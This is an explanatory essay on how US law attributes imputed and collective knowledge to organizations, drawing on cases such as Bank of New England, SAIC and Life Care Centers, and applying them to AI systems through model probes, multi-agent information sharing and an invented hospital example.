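# Collective and Imputed Knowledge in AI Systems: Whether the Model, Its Deployer or Its Developer Knows a Risk That the System Represents

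## What it means to say that a company or an AI system knew something

A company has no mind to examine, so courts decide what it knew by looking to the people who act for it. They may treat what one employee knew as the company's knowledge (imputed knowledge) or add together what several employees each knew in part (collective knowledge). AI systems raise the problem in an unfamiliar form, because the signs of coming harm may be in a model's internal calculations, in the separate files of several automated assistants, or in a log that nobody opens. Harm may then occur without any person having known of the risk.

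### Why it matters who knew

A pharmacist who knowingly hands over the wrong tablets has done something much worse than one who does so by mistake, even if the tablets and the patient are the same. The law makes a similar distinction. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) lists American offences that require the accused to have acted knowingly, including mail and wire fraud, money laundering and tax fraud. Such requirements separate conduct that deserves punishment from conduct that only causes harm. They also rank offences, treating intended harm as worse than knowing harm, and knowing harm as worse than careless harm. In one corporate case, General Motors agreed to pay $900 million in a Justice Department investigation of an ignition-switch defect that reportedly caused more than 120 deaths. Prosecutors pursued the company while they tried to find out which of its people had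 known about the defect.

Knowledge matters outside criminal law too. DeMott (2003) notes in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* that knowledge can turn an act into a civil wrong, supply a defence, bind a buyer to someone else's claim on a property, or decide whether a person asserted a right in time. But some claims don't depend on knowledge, so a finding that nobody knew would not end every case. A seller who warrants that a painting is genuine has broken the warranty if the painting is a fake, whatever the seller believed.

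*Scienter*, Latin for "knowingly", is the legal term for the guilty state of mind that a law requires. According to the encyclopedia entry *Scienter*, the word overlaps with *mens rea*, the criminal law term, but also covers the knowledge that many civil claims require. Recklessness broadly means disregarding a serious risk that one knows about, and it is enough for scienter under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Securities—Knowingly and Recklessly*. Willful blindness means strongly suspecting that something is true and deliberately not checking.

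### Actual, constructive, imputed and collective knowledge

A person has actual knowledge of a fact only if that person is aware of it. A homeowner who receives a builder's letter about a rotten beam does not gain actual knowledge of the problem until he reads the letter. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this distinction strictly in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020). Christopher Sulyma, who worked at Intel from 2010 to 2012, sued the administrators of his two Intel retirement plans in October 2015, alleging that they had put too much of the money into hedge funds and other expensive assets. The statute gave him six years from the breach to sue, but only three from the day he had "actual knowledge" of it. The administrators had emailed him notices, and their records showed that he had repeatedly visited the website that hosted the documents, but he testified that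 he did not remember reviewing them.

The justices sided with Sulyma unanimously. They held that a person who is unaware of a fact lacks actual knowledge of it, "however close at hand the fact might be". They added that the other side may still use circumstantial evidence to prove awareness, so a bare denial may not be enough.

Awareness also need not amount to certainty. Most philosophers think knowledge requires something like justified true belief. Diamantis explains that criminal law does not require the justification. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, awareness of a high probability that something is true can count as knowledge.

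Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to a party because it should have discovered a fact, whether or not it did. For example, a customer might slip on milk that has been on a supermarket floor all afternoon without the manager seeing it. Under the jury charge in the South Carolina Bar's *Premises Liability* (2016), the supermarket has constructive notice if the hazard had been there long enough that reasonable care should have uncovered it.

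FindLaw's legal dictionary blurs the boundary of actual knowledge by giving the term a second sense, awareness of information that would lead a reasonable person to inquire further. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar definition in another dictionary, called it "somewhat puzzling", and declined to equate it with actual knowledge as people normally understand the phrase. An employee who sees a warning light and does nothing could have actual knowledge of the problem in this second sense without necessarily having it in the ordinary one.

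Imputed knowledge is knowledge that one party has and the law treats as another's. In DeMott's example, an art collector asks a dealer to sell a painting for her. The dealer knows that it is a skilful nineteenth-century forgery, tells neither the collector nor the buyer, and sells it as a Vermeer. If the law imputes his knowledge to her, the buyer can sue her for fraud, though she believed the painting was real. DeMott grants that this looks strange, since nobody learns a fact merely by having a relationship with someone who knows it. She answers that this legal fiction deceives no one, because everyone involved recognises it as a way of assigning responsibility.

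Trans-Lex's *Attribution of knowledge to principal*, a principle of transnational business law, goes further and makes the principal answerable for facts that the agent "ought to have known", which combines constructive knowledge with imputation. Courts add to the confusion by using the verb "impute" for both. A party has constructive knowledge because it failed to look, whereas knowledge is imputed to it because of its relationship with someone else who knew.

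In the law of agency, an "agent" is someone who acts for another, the principal, and under the principal's control, whereas in AI it is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps. Calling the program an agent does not settle whether it can ever fill the legal role.

Collective knowledge is the sum of what an organization's members separately know, treated as the organization's own. Suppose a mechanic at a garage hears that one batch of brake hoses splits under pressure, and a colleague who has not heard this fits a hose from the batch to a customer's car. Neither knows that the car is dangerous, but a court can add the two facts together, which is called aggregation, and find that the garage knew. Under *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the ordinary American rule for corporate crime, prosecutors must find a single employee with all the knowledge that the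 offence requires, and no one at this garage has it. The collective knowledge doctrine, best known from a 1987 decision against the Bank of New England, removes that requirement.

Diamantis thinks that both rules miss the distinction between having information and knowing what follows from it. In his example, someone who is handed $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to tell whether they have five dollars, but doesn't know the answer until they add the amounts and get $4.94. He argues that *respondeat superior* treats information scattered through a company as no knowledge at all, while the collective doctrine risks treating all of it as knowledge.

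### Where an AI system holds information, and who can see it

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. When the model receives text, it splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes further numbers, called activations, for each token, layer by layer. The activations are lost once the model has finished unless someone saves them. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers with 3,584 activations per token in each, or about 100,000 per token in total. A working product also stores information outside the model.

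| Place | What it holds | Who can ordinarily see it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whatever the model learned in training, in no readable form | The developer, or anyone if the developer publishes them |
| Activations | The model's calculations on the text it is processing | Whoever runs the model on their own machines: usually the developer, sometimes a deployer that hosts an open model |
| An agent's context and memory | The documents, messages and notes that this one agent has received | The deployer's staff, if they look; other agents only if someone connects them |
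| Logs | Past inputs, outputs and actions | The deployer, and the developer as far as contracts and its own record-keeping allow |
| Automated flags | Marks that monitoring software puts on risky messages or actions | Whoever runs the monitor |
| Probe readings | A score for one kind of information in the activations | Whoever has both the probe and the activations, in most cases the developer |

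An internal representation is a pattern in a model's activations that carries information about something, whether or not that information appears in the output. When a model reads about dangerous situations, some combination of its activations may be consistently higher than when it reads about safe ones. A probe is a small classifier that detects such a pattern. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers make one. They choose a concept, label a set of texts according to whether the concept is present, and train the classifier to predict the labels from the activations alone. A probe therefore finds only the concepts that researchers chose to look for.

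Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the working details from Google DeepMind. They run the labelled texts through the model and record the activations at one layer near the middle. In the simplest design, the probe has a learned list of numbers, w, which it multiplies with the activations x of each token before averaging over all n tokens:

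score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

If the score passes a set threshold, the system can interrupt the model. Running the probe takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Google has put similar probes into public versions of Gemini to detect misuse, not medical danger.

Other developers combine several monitors. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes OpenAI's use of moderation models, safety classifiers and monitors of a model's reasoning, and Anthropic's work on combining classifiers with probes. Software can act on a monitor's flag, for example by blocking a reply, without anyone seeing the flag.

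A model can carry information about a danger that its answer leaves out. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short clinical cases, which physicians had classified as hazardous (144) or harmless (256). Some of the hazards involved drugs that are unsafe for patients with kidney disease. The model's answers identified 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45 percent. A probe on its activations had an AUROC of 98.2 percent, which means it would score a random hazardous case above a random harmless one about 98 times in 100. These measures differ, so the gap between the two percentages does not show how many hazards the model represented but left out of its answers. Researchers also disagree about how far to trust probes. Still, the probe could read information about the hazards from the activations that the answers often omitted. *What the model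 knows but does not say* (2026) reports a similar mismatch after translating a medical model's activations into plain language.

Sometimes information missing from a model's decision appears in ordinary words in its written reasoning. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared the written reasoning of several models with their final decisions on cancer cases. In 3.1 to 9.1 percent of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the decision did not reflect it. A mention does not show that the model concluded the step was correct, since a model may name an option before rejecting it. But a deployer or developer can find these mentions without a probe if it keeps the text and someone reads it.

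When relevant facts are spread across several agents, the agents may never combine them. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks that a group can solve only by pooling its members' information. In one task, four agents choose among three places of refuge. All four know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill, so the hill looks like a poor choice. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge on another route, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent with all the facts.

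The agents could use a fact once one of them had mentioned it, but they failed to ask what the others might know. People have the same weakness. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 38.5 percent, while people who had all the information scored 60.4 percent. *Consilience* (2026) also cites a meta-analysis in which groups spent far more of their discussion on facts that everyone already had than on other facts. The models that Li and colleagues tested are several generations old, and a simple protocol for exchanging information raised the scores substantially, so whether agents combine their facts depends partly on how the system is designed.

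### An invented example: the hospital

In a fictional example, a hospital (the deployer) prepares its discharge papers with an assistant that runs on the model and servers of another company (the developer). One of the assistant's agents reads a new prescription for a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. Another agent holds the patient's blood results, which show that her kidneys are failing. Neither agent passes its information on.

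The assistant then drafts the discharge note from the ward notes, which include the dose and a passing remark that the patient has been drowsy and has hardly passed urine. While the model writes, its activations contain a pattern that a probe would link to a dangerous dose. The note contains no warning. The hospital's logs hold both the prescription and the blood results, but nobody reads them together. The developer has a probe for dangerous doses from its own safety testing but does not run it on the hospital's traffic. The patient goes home, takes the drug as directed and is seriously harmed.

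No human being in this story had actual knowledge of the danger. The model might be said to have known, since something in its activations tracked the risk while it wrote the note. So might the hospital, which chose to use the system and had both facts in its own records, or the developer, which could have read the pattern with a tool it already had. It is also possible that nobody knew, because no one had put the facts together, just as no one had added up the three sums of money. In that case the patient could still sue for negligence, which does not require proof that anyone knew of the danger, but a charge that someone had knowingly put her at risk would fail.

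## The argument for adding up what employees know

To find that the hospital in the example knew of the danger, a court would have to combine facts that no single person held. American courts have combined facts in this way since at least 1951, at first mostly in prosecutions of trucking companies. The decision that made the practice famous, the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), concerned a bank that failed to report large cash withdrawals. (The First Circuit is the federal appeals court that sits in Boston.)

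### The withdrawals at the Bank of New England

Treasury regulations required a bank to file a report within fifteen days whenever a customer deposited or withdrew more than $10,000 in cash. A willful failure to file became a felony if it was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

James McDonough withdrew large sums in cash from the bank's Prudential branch several times a month. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he asked for counter checks, which are blank checks that a teller encodes with the customer's account number. He made each check out to cash for between $5,000 and $9,000, then handed two, three or four of them to one teller at the same time and received a single sum, always more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

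Prosecutors charged the bank with 36 failures to report, McDonough with helping it, and two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy, with related offenses. Five of the 36 counts were eliminated because McDonough had taken cashier's checks instead of cash on those days. The jury acquitted McDonough and both head tellers but convicted the bank on all 31 remaining counts.

On appeal, the bank argued that the rules had not made clear that several checks could add up to one reportable withdrawal. The First Circuit disagreed. The regulations defined a transaction as a physical transfer of currency from one person to another, and each time one teller had handed McDonough a single sum. Every teller who served him therefore saw a complete reportable withdrawal, and nobody had to combine what several employees had seen.

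The harder question was what the bank knew about the law. People can usually commit a crime without knowing that it is illegal, but this statute punished only willful failures to report. Prosecutors had to prove that the bank knew of its duty to report and specifically intended to disregard it.

### What the judge told the jury

The trial judge gave the jurors two ways to find that the bank knew about the duty. The first was ordinary imputation, under which the bank knew that multiple checks required a report if any employee had learned this in the course of the job.

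The second was collective knowledge. The judge said that if employee A had learned one facet of the reporting requirement on the job, B another and C a third, the bank "knows them all". Suppose A knew that cash withdrawals above $10,000 needed a report, B knew that checks cashed together counted as one withdrawal, and C knew that the duty covered company accounts as well as personal ones. Under this instruction, the bank knew the whole rule even if none of the three could have stated it.

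The jury had to decide willfulness separately from knowledge, and the judge again gave it two ways to do so. The bank acted willfully if one employee, acting within the scope of the job, willfully failed to file, or if the failure came from "flagrant organizational indifference". To decide whether there was such indifference, the jurors were to consider what the bank had done to inform its staff of the law, whether it checked that they complied, how it responded to information it received, and whether it carried out its stated policies. The D.C. Circuit later relied on this separation between knowledge and willfulness when it read the case narrowly.

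An employee can hardly intend to break a rule she doesn't fully know. So adding up what A, B and C know would matter mainly to a juror who found that the organization as a whole acted willfully.

The bank objected that the knowledge instruction let the jury convict it only for poor internal communication. The First Circuit replied that companies divide their duties and operations into small components, and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of those components. Because the bank had the divided structure common to all large corporations, the judges considered the instruction "not only proper but necessary". They also noted that the trial judge had told the jury not to convict for accidents or mistakes.

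### How much the adding up did

The First Circuit also described considerable evidence of what individual employees knew. Orlandella and Murphy knew how McDonough made his withdrawals and knew about the duty to file reports. A bank auditor had discussed with them the duty to report a customer's multiple transactions in one day. In May 1983, the month of the first charged withdrawal, a project coordinator sent a memo on the same subject to every branch manager and head teller. Simona Wong, a former teller, testified that she had learned from Murphy that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. She also said that Murphy once deliberately filed no report because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees guessed that McDonough was a bookie and suspected that he was arranging his withdrawals to avoid the reports.

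Jurors who believed all of Wong's testimony could find that Murphy knew the rule, knew the facts and chose not to file. That is enough to convict a bank under *respondeat superior*, so for that one occasion, at least, they did not need to add up what different employees knew.

The jury's acquittal of Murphy complicates this account. The jurors may have doubted that she meant to break the law, and convicted the bank because of its indifference as an organization. Even then, they could have found that the bank knew the rule because Murphy or Wong knew it. The opinion does not show how they reasoned. The case is therefore good authority that a judge may give a collective knowledge instruction, but much weaker evidence that any company has been found guilty only because a court added up what different employees knew.

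The fragments in the instruction were also unusual because they were parts of a legal rule. Diamantis's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* gives a harder example, in which the fragments are facts. Tellers at two branches of a bank each see a customer withdraw $5,500, and neither realises that it is the same man. A third employee knows that cash transactions totalling more than $10,000 need a report. Before anyone at the bank could know that a report was due, someone would have to recognise the customer, add the two sums and compare the total with the limit. The hospital's information was similarly scattered.

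### The trucking cases

The First Circuit cited five earlier decisions to support the instruction, four of them about trucking companies. Federal rules limited how long a driver could work without rest. Drivers recorded their hours in daily logs, and their employers had to make sure the logs were accurate.

In *Inland Freight Lines v. United States* (1951), a jury convicted a carrier on five counts over false logs. The company's files also held reports that contradicted the logs. One employee knew what the logs contained and another knew what the reports contained, but nobody knew that they conflicted. The Tenth Circuit attributed both employees' knowledge to the company, though it reversed the convictions and ordered a new trial.

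Twenty years later, a trial judge in the District of Minnesota relied on that reasoning in *United States v. Sawyer Transport, Inc.* (1971). Sawyer used about 300 drivers a day and so received some 9,000 logs a month. Several logs showed a driver off duty or somewhere else when police were citing him, usually for an overweight load. Sawyer had known of the citations at the time and in several cases had paid the fine or posted bail, but different employees handled the citations and the logs. The judge held that the company could not excuse itself by saying that neither group knew what the other did. In *United States v. Sawyer Transport Inc* (1972), the Eighth Circuit upheld the finding of guilty knowledge and the fines of $200 on each of eight counts.

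In the Fifth Circuit's *Steere Tank Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1964), as in the bank's case, one person knew of the wrongdoing. The dispatcher at the drivers' terminal was aware that they were falsifying their logs. Steere kept those logs in Albuquerque and the records of the drivers' entry into Colorado in Dallas. A simple comparison would have exposed the false entries, but because the dispatcher knew, the conviction did not depend on combining the two sets of records.

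Adding up what employees knew mattered more to the outcome in *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C., Inc.* (Western District of Virginia, 1974), the source of the passage that the First Circuit quoted. T.I.M.E.-D.C., a carrier, had too many absent drivers at its terminal in Winchester, Virginia. In about September 1972 it began sending drivers who called in sick an "unexcused absence" letter, which they could cancel with a doctor's note. It posted no explanation of the policy, and witnesses disagreed about whether the dispatcher mentioned the doctor's note to the two drivers in the case.

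The first driver, Loring Nail, hurt his back on September 8, and his wife phoned to say he could not work. When Nail heard about the letter, he phoned to put himself back on the schedule and drove to Baltimore and back. On October 21 the wife of the second driver, Carlton Brown, phoned to say he had an ear infection. Brown also decided to work because of the letter. By his account, his wife had spoken to one dispatcher and he then spoke to another. He set off for Knoxville that night, stopped after 110 miles, vomited and called the company for help.

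The law forbade a carrier from knowingly and willfully letting a driver work when illness made it unsafe. The judge acquitted the company over Nail but convicted it over Brown and fined it $100. The verdicts differed because, between the two trips, the drivers' union had filed a grievance about the letters, which put the company on notice that many drivers were worried about them. The company knew from the grievance that its letters might be pushing sick drivers to work, and its dispatchers knew that Brown had called in sick and then changed his mind. Taken together, these facts suggested that Brown was still ill when he asked for his shift back. The judge wrote that a company "cannot plead innocence" by arguing that no single employee had gathered all the information and understood what it meant.

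Courts sometimes went beyond adding up what employees knew. In the Eighth Circuit's *Riss & Company v. United States* (1958), the drivers' logs recorded shifts of 12 to 15½ hours at the wheel, when the limit was ten. A clerk in St. Louis, whose job was to check the logs, reported nothing, and the logs then went to the head office in Kansas City. Nobody at Riss admitted to having noticed. The company had an elaborate safety programme, with its own patrol cars and prizes for careful drivers, but the judges upheld its conviction on fourteen counts, reasoning that it had the means to detect the violations. This is closer to constructive knowledge than to collective knowledge, because each log revealed a violation by itself and nobody needed to combine anything. The judge in *T.I.M.E.-D.C.* used both ideas in the same opinion without separating them.

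All these trucking offences were regulatory, "willfully" could mean plain indifference to the rules, and the fines were small, such as $100 or $200. The Bank of New England faced felony charges with a maximum fine of $500,000 on each count, and its jury had to find a specific intent to disregard the law. The First Circuit applied the doctrine from the trucking cases to these much more serious charges with little discussion of the difference.

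### Why a company should answer for what it divides

When government inspectors complained about the false logs, Sawyer's managers replied that checking them all would cost too much. This helps explain why a court might want to add up what employees know. Sawyer could run 300 drivers a day because it split the paperwork among its staff, and it kept whatever it saved by not having anyone compare the results.

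A man who owns a single truck and does his own paperwork might pay his driver's fine for an overweight load in Wisconsin, then that evening file a log showing the driver at home in bed when the police stopped him. He would know that the log was false. If courts required one employee to know all the facts, the owner would be guilty and Sawyer would not, only because Sawyer is larger, although both had filed the same false log.

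Large organizations also rely on information divided among their employees whenever it helps them. No employee of a big bank could list everyone who owes it money, yet the bank collects the debts, and it would be odd for a borrower to reply that the bank did not know about the loan. It is hard to see why a company that uses all of its information to earn money should be judged only on what a single employee knew when it is prosecuted.

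A rule that looks for one fully informed employee would also reward companies for keeping their staff uninformed. Diamantis warns that a company can spread information so thinly that nobody ever "knows" it. A company can do this without planning to. DeMott observes that agents have reason to keep quiet about facts they think the principal would rather not hear, and that imputation takes this into account. She is describing a single agent, but in a large company many employees may each hold back a small part of the same bad news. Imputing one person's knowledge at a time would then never recover the whole.

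A court can add up what employees know without treating every failure of communication as a crime. In the bank's case, prosecutors still had to prove willfulness, and the judge who convicted Sawyer accepted that inadvertence or negligence alone might not be enough. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an essay that draws on research into how large organizations regulate themselves, would reserve the collective knowledge instruction for companies whose internal controls have become too weak to do what the law requires. Such a rule would come close to imposing a duty on companies to organize their information.

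The argument is most persuasive when a company had reason to suspect what its separate records would show together. In 1967, an inspector told Sawyer's president about apparently false logs, and another inspector had raised log violations with Steere in four years before the offences. T.I.M.E.-D.C. had the union's grievance when Brown called, but not when Nail did. A company that divides its work in the ordinary way and has had no warning does not obviously gain from its ignorance. Perhaps for this reason, courts have used the doctrine sparingly. The law firm Covington's guide *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) says it appears only sporadically in the case law.

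### Which pieces the rule would add at the hospital

Suppose prosecutors charge the hospital with knowingly putting its patient at risk, and the doctors and nurses who treated her are its employees. The First Circuit's rule adds up what employees learn in the course of their jobs, so it would cover only some of the information in the story.

| Information | Who or what held it | Would the rule add it to the hospital's knowledge? |
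|---|---|---|
| The drug and its dose | The doctor who prescribed it, one of the assistant's agents, the logs | Yes, through the doctor |
| The patient's failing kidneys | Another agent, the logs | Only if a member of staff had read the blood results |
| Her drowsiness and lack of urine | Whoever wrote the ward notes | Yes |
| That this drug leaves the body through the kidneys | Doctors and pharmacists, from their training | Yes, if anyone on the staff knew it |
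| The pattern in the model's activations | The developer's servers | No |
| The existence of a probe for dangerous doses | The developer's staff | No, because they work for another company |

Whether the existing rule is enough depends on who or what read the blood results. If a laboratory technician had read them, a court could add up what the hospital's own people knew without mentioning the AI system. If only the software had processed them, the court could not count the most important fact under the rule as the First Circuit stated it. It would have to extend the rule, either by treating the agent as if it were an employee or by treating the hospital's logs as part of what the hospital knew.

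The trucking cases give some support for counting the hospital's logs toward what it knew. The judge in Sawyer's case spoke of knowledge that the company could have gleaned "from its own records". But different employees had dealt with each set of Sawyer's records, while nobody had read the hospital's logs. Riss is a closer match because no one there admitted to noticing what the company's logs showed, though Riss had assigned a clerk to check them. The case would be more useful to a prosecutor if the hospital had assigned a nurse to review automated flags and she had left them unread.

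Even after the facts are added together, someone still has to conclude that this dose is dangerous for this patient, just as a further conclusion is needed with the two tellers. A doctor who knew the drug, the dose and the blood results would see the danger at once, and the judge in *T.I.M.E.-D.C.* was willing to attribute a less obvious conclusion to a company.

If the offence required only knowledge, the hospital might then be guilty. If it also required willfulness, prosecutors would have to show either that an employee acted willfully, which nobody in the story did, or that the hospital was flagrantly indifferent. They would ask whether the hospital had warned its staff about the assistant's limits, whether anyone checked the discharge notes, and what it did after earlier mistakes. Without earlier mistakes to point to, their case would be more like Nail's than Brown's.

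## The argument against adding up what employees know

Diamantis notes that many judges and lawyers have distrusted the collective knowledge doctrine. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained why at length in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), an opinion by Judge Tatel. A jury had found that a government contractor knowingly made false claims, but the court set that finding aside because the jurors might have reached it by adding up what different employees knew.

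### The nuclear regulator's adviser

In 1992 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to help it decide when companies could recycle slightly radioactive material and sell it without restriction. Because such advice is less reliable if the adviser also works for firms that want to sell the material, SAIC promised to avoid conflicts of interest and to disclose any that arose. It repeated these promises whenever the two sides modified the contract, and in a second contract in 1999.

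In October 1999 a member of the public told an open NRC meeting that SAIC had conflicting clients. SAIC then disclosed that it was working for two contractors, British Nuclear Fuels and Bechtel Jacobs, on cleaning up a government nuclear site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Both jobs involved recycling contaminated material. An SAIC vice-president who worked on the NRC contract was also on the board of a trade association that campaigned for national recycling standards. SAIC said it had reasonably seen no conflict, because the NRC did not regulate work at the Department of Energy's own sites.

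The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. SAIC's invoices described its work accurately, but the government argued that each one also implied that SAIC was keeping its promises about conflicts. The jury found 60 false claims and 17 false statements, which cost SAIC about $6.5 million after the trial judge tripled the damages and added penalties. For breach of contract, which requires no knowledge, the jury awarded $78. Part of the difference came from a faulty instruction to ignore the value of SAIC's work. But the penalties alone were $577,500, and SAIC owed them only if it had acted knowingly.

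The trial judge had told the jurors that they could find in either of two ways that SAIC had acted knowingly. They could identify one employee who knew of a conflict, or who was deliberately or recklessly ignorant of it. Or they could combine what all the employees and agents had learned at work into "one collective pool of information", if that pool gave "a reasonably complete picture" of the false claims.

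Tatel and his two colleagues rejected pooling employees' knowledge. It allowed a finding that SAIC knew even if nobody there was aware of both the NRC contract and the other clients, and the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. They accepted that the jury could have reached the same verdict without pooling, since some employees knew about both the conflict rules and the clients. But the government's lawyers had relied on it repeatedly in their closing arguments, so the judges could not be confident that it had made no difference. They left the contract verdict in place and sent the fraud claims back for a new trial. The case was still before the trial court when Chief Judge Roberts ruled on it in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2013).

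### Negligence treated as knowledge

Tatel objected mainly that the pool punished companies for "a type of loose constructive knowledge". If one department knows about a contract, another knows about a client and nobody connects the two, the company may have been careless. Once a court calls the combined facts knowledge, the company pays a penalty that Congress designed for fraud. When Congress defined "knowingly" in 1986, the Senate committee had in mind executives who shield themselves from learning about their subordinates' false claims. It said it did not want to punish honest mistakes or mere negligence.

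The government relied on the Bank of New England's case, which Tatel distinguished on two grounds. He wrote that the bank's jury could add up what employees knew, but its finding of wrongful intent had depended on specific employees, whereas SAIC's jury could use combined knowledge to satisfy the whole mental requirement. He gave more weight to a difference between the statutes. The First Circuit had thought collective knowledge necessary because a company could otherwise escape liability by dividing information among its staff. The False Claims Act already deals with that danger. Tatel wrote that if a contractor's structure kept it from learning the facts that made its claims false, a plaintiff may be able to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard.

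This concession answers much of the worry that companies will profit from keeping their staff uninformed. A company can't win just by showing that nobody knew, and a plaintiff can rely on evidence about the company's systems rather than any one employee's thoughts. Sawyer Transport, whose managers said that checking all the drivers' logs would cost too much, might well have lost under Tatel's test too. But he would not hold a company liable simply because its employees had the relevant pieces of information between them. The plaintiff must also prove that the failure to connect those pieces was deliberate or reckless, and recklessness in his court meant something worse than ordinary gross negligence. The concession helps less under a statute that requires actual knowledge, because recklessness is not enough to meet that requirement.

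Courts can also decline to pool employees' knowledge without requiring one employee to know everything. In *US ex rel. Edwin P. Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Company* (2003), Shedd's opinion for the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned a contract to train workers at a nuclear site in South Carolina. Westinghouse, which managed much of the site for the Department of Energy, chose a firm called General Physics over a cheaper bidder. An employee of General Physics had helped prepare Westinghouse's confidential papers on the contract, and then helped write his own firm's bid. General Physics nevertheless certified that it had no conflict of interest, and William Bowers, a procurement specialist, passed the certificate to the department.

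There was no evidence that Bowers knew about the conflict. James Smith, the manager in charge, had heard about it from a colleague, but there was no evidence that he knew about the certificate. Westinghouse argued that it was not liable because no "single actor" had known both. The judges rejected that rule because they thought companies would respond by setting up separate certifying offices whose staff knew nothing about the contracts they signed for. They found it enough that Smith knew every fact that made the certificate false, and upheld a penalty of $195,000.

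Shedd contrasted this with a case in which Smith knew only that General Physics had seen confidential papers, a second employee knew only that it was bidding, and a third knew only that a certificate had gone to the department. Finding knowledge in that case would mean piecing together "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge", a phrase that Tatel later quoted. The Fourth Circuit did not decide whether a court could ever do so. Its approach covers a company that separates the person who knows about the wrongdoing from the person who signs the form, but not the hospital in the example, where no one knew that anything was wrong.

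### Adding up knowledge but not intent

Some judges would allow a court to add up the facts that employees know, but not their states of mind. Judge Silberman made this distinction for the D.C. Circuit in *Mohammad Ali Saba v. Compagnie Nationale Air France* (1996). Saba had shipped 575 carpets from Salzburg to Dulles Airport, outside Washington. Air France's staff in Austria ignored the airline's packing rules, leaving gaps in the plastic covers and using containers whose doors did not close properly. At Dulles, the airline's agent had no room in its warehouse and left the carpets outdoors for five days, where rain damaged 86 of them.

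An international treaty limited Air France's liability to about $9 a pound unless it had committed willful misconduct. The trial judge found that the series of mistakes as a whole amounted to willful misconduct. Silberman reversed him because Saba had not shown that the packers knew the carpets would be out in the rain, or that the staff at Dulles knew the packing would fail. Silberman wrote in a footnote that several employees' negligence could not by itself combine "to create a wrongful corporate intent".

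It makes sense to distinguish knowledge from intention, because different people's knowledge is easier to combine than their intentions. If one employee knows a customer's address and another knows his birthday, the company can use both facts even if the two employees never meet. But if one neighbour carelessly leaves a gate open, another carelessly lets a dog off its lead, and the dog attacks the postman, their carelessness doesn't add up to an intention to harm him.

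The highest court in Massachusetts applied similar reasoning to a death in a nursing home. Justice Cowin's opinion in *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.* (2010) described the evidence prosecutors expected to present. Julia McCauley, a resident with dementia, used a wheelchair and had repeatedly tried to leave by the front doors. Her doctor ordered that she always wear a bracelet that would sound an alarm and lock the doors if she came near them. A nurse had to check the bracelet once a day and tick a box on McCauley's treatment sheet.

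In January 2004 an administrative employee misunderstood an instruction to "clean up" the sheets and deleted the bracelet orders. Two nurses were supposed to check every sheet independently each month. Both missed the deletion in February, only one nurse checked in March, and nobody checked in April. On the night of April 16 a substitute nurse, who did not know McCauley, saw no order on her sheet, so did not look for a bracelet. The next morning McCauley went out through the front doors without a bracelet, fell down eight steps and died.

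Prosecutors charged the company with involuntary manslaughter, which in Massachusetts requires wanton or reckless conduct, and with knowingly and willfully neglecting a resident. They charged no employee, and instead proposed to combine what the regular nurses knew about the bracelet, what others knew about McCauley's attempts to leave, the deletion of the order and the substitute's failure to check. The justices unanimously refused. Cowin wrote that negligent acts do not become reckless when added together, and that at least one employee must have had the state of mind the crime requires. A lawyer whose group had supported the company told WBUR's *Mass. High Court* (2010) that the prosecutors' theory would have brought the consequences of a conviction "where nobody has committed a crime".

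Cowin noted that Massachusetts courts had allowed employees' knowledge to be added up in civil cases, though even there they would not combine several employees' actions to establish a state of mind. The ruling did not end the prosecution. Some staff said they had discussed the deletions with a nursing supervisor, who later checked McCauley's sheet and left the order off. She denied knowing about the deletions at the time, but an earlier judge had found enough evidence to proceed against the company on her conduct alone.

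McCauley's case is close to the invented hospital case, where staff also knew different facts about a patient and nobody saw the danger. A Massachusetts court might agree in a civil suit that the hospital knew those facts, but it could not convict the hospital of manslaughter without finding that someone had been reckless.

Judge Wald, who dissented in Saba's case, gave the best reply. Silberman had complained that liability was steadily expanding, but she was more worried about "creeping unaccountability", in which customers pay for the accumulated negligence of employees who each do one small part of a job. She also thought that the agent's staff at Dulles could see how badly Air France had packed the carpets. Her warning is a good reason to make companies pay for accumulated negligence, but it doesn't show that anyone meant harm. Saba could still recover damages for negligence up to the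 treaty's limit. Similarly, the Massachusetts ruling was about criminal charges, and a civil claim for negligence doesn't require a reckless employee.

What many people in a company know can also be evidence of what one of them intended. The D.C. Circuit (2009) used it this way in the federal government's fraud case against Philip Morris and other cigarette makers. The trial judge had partly relied on a theory of "collective intent", under which a company intends to deceive if its public statements contradict what its employees collectively know. The appeals judges were "dubious" of the theory but did not need to rule on it.

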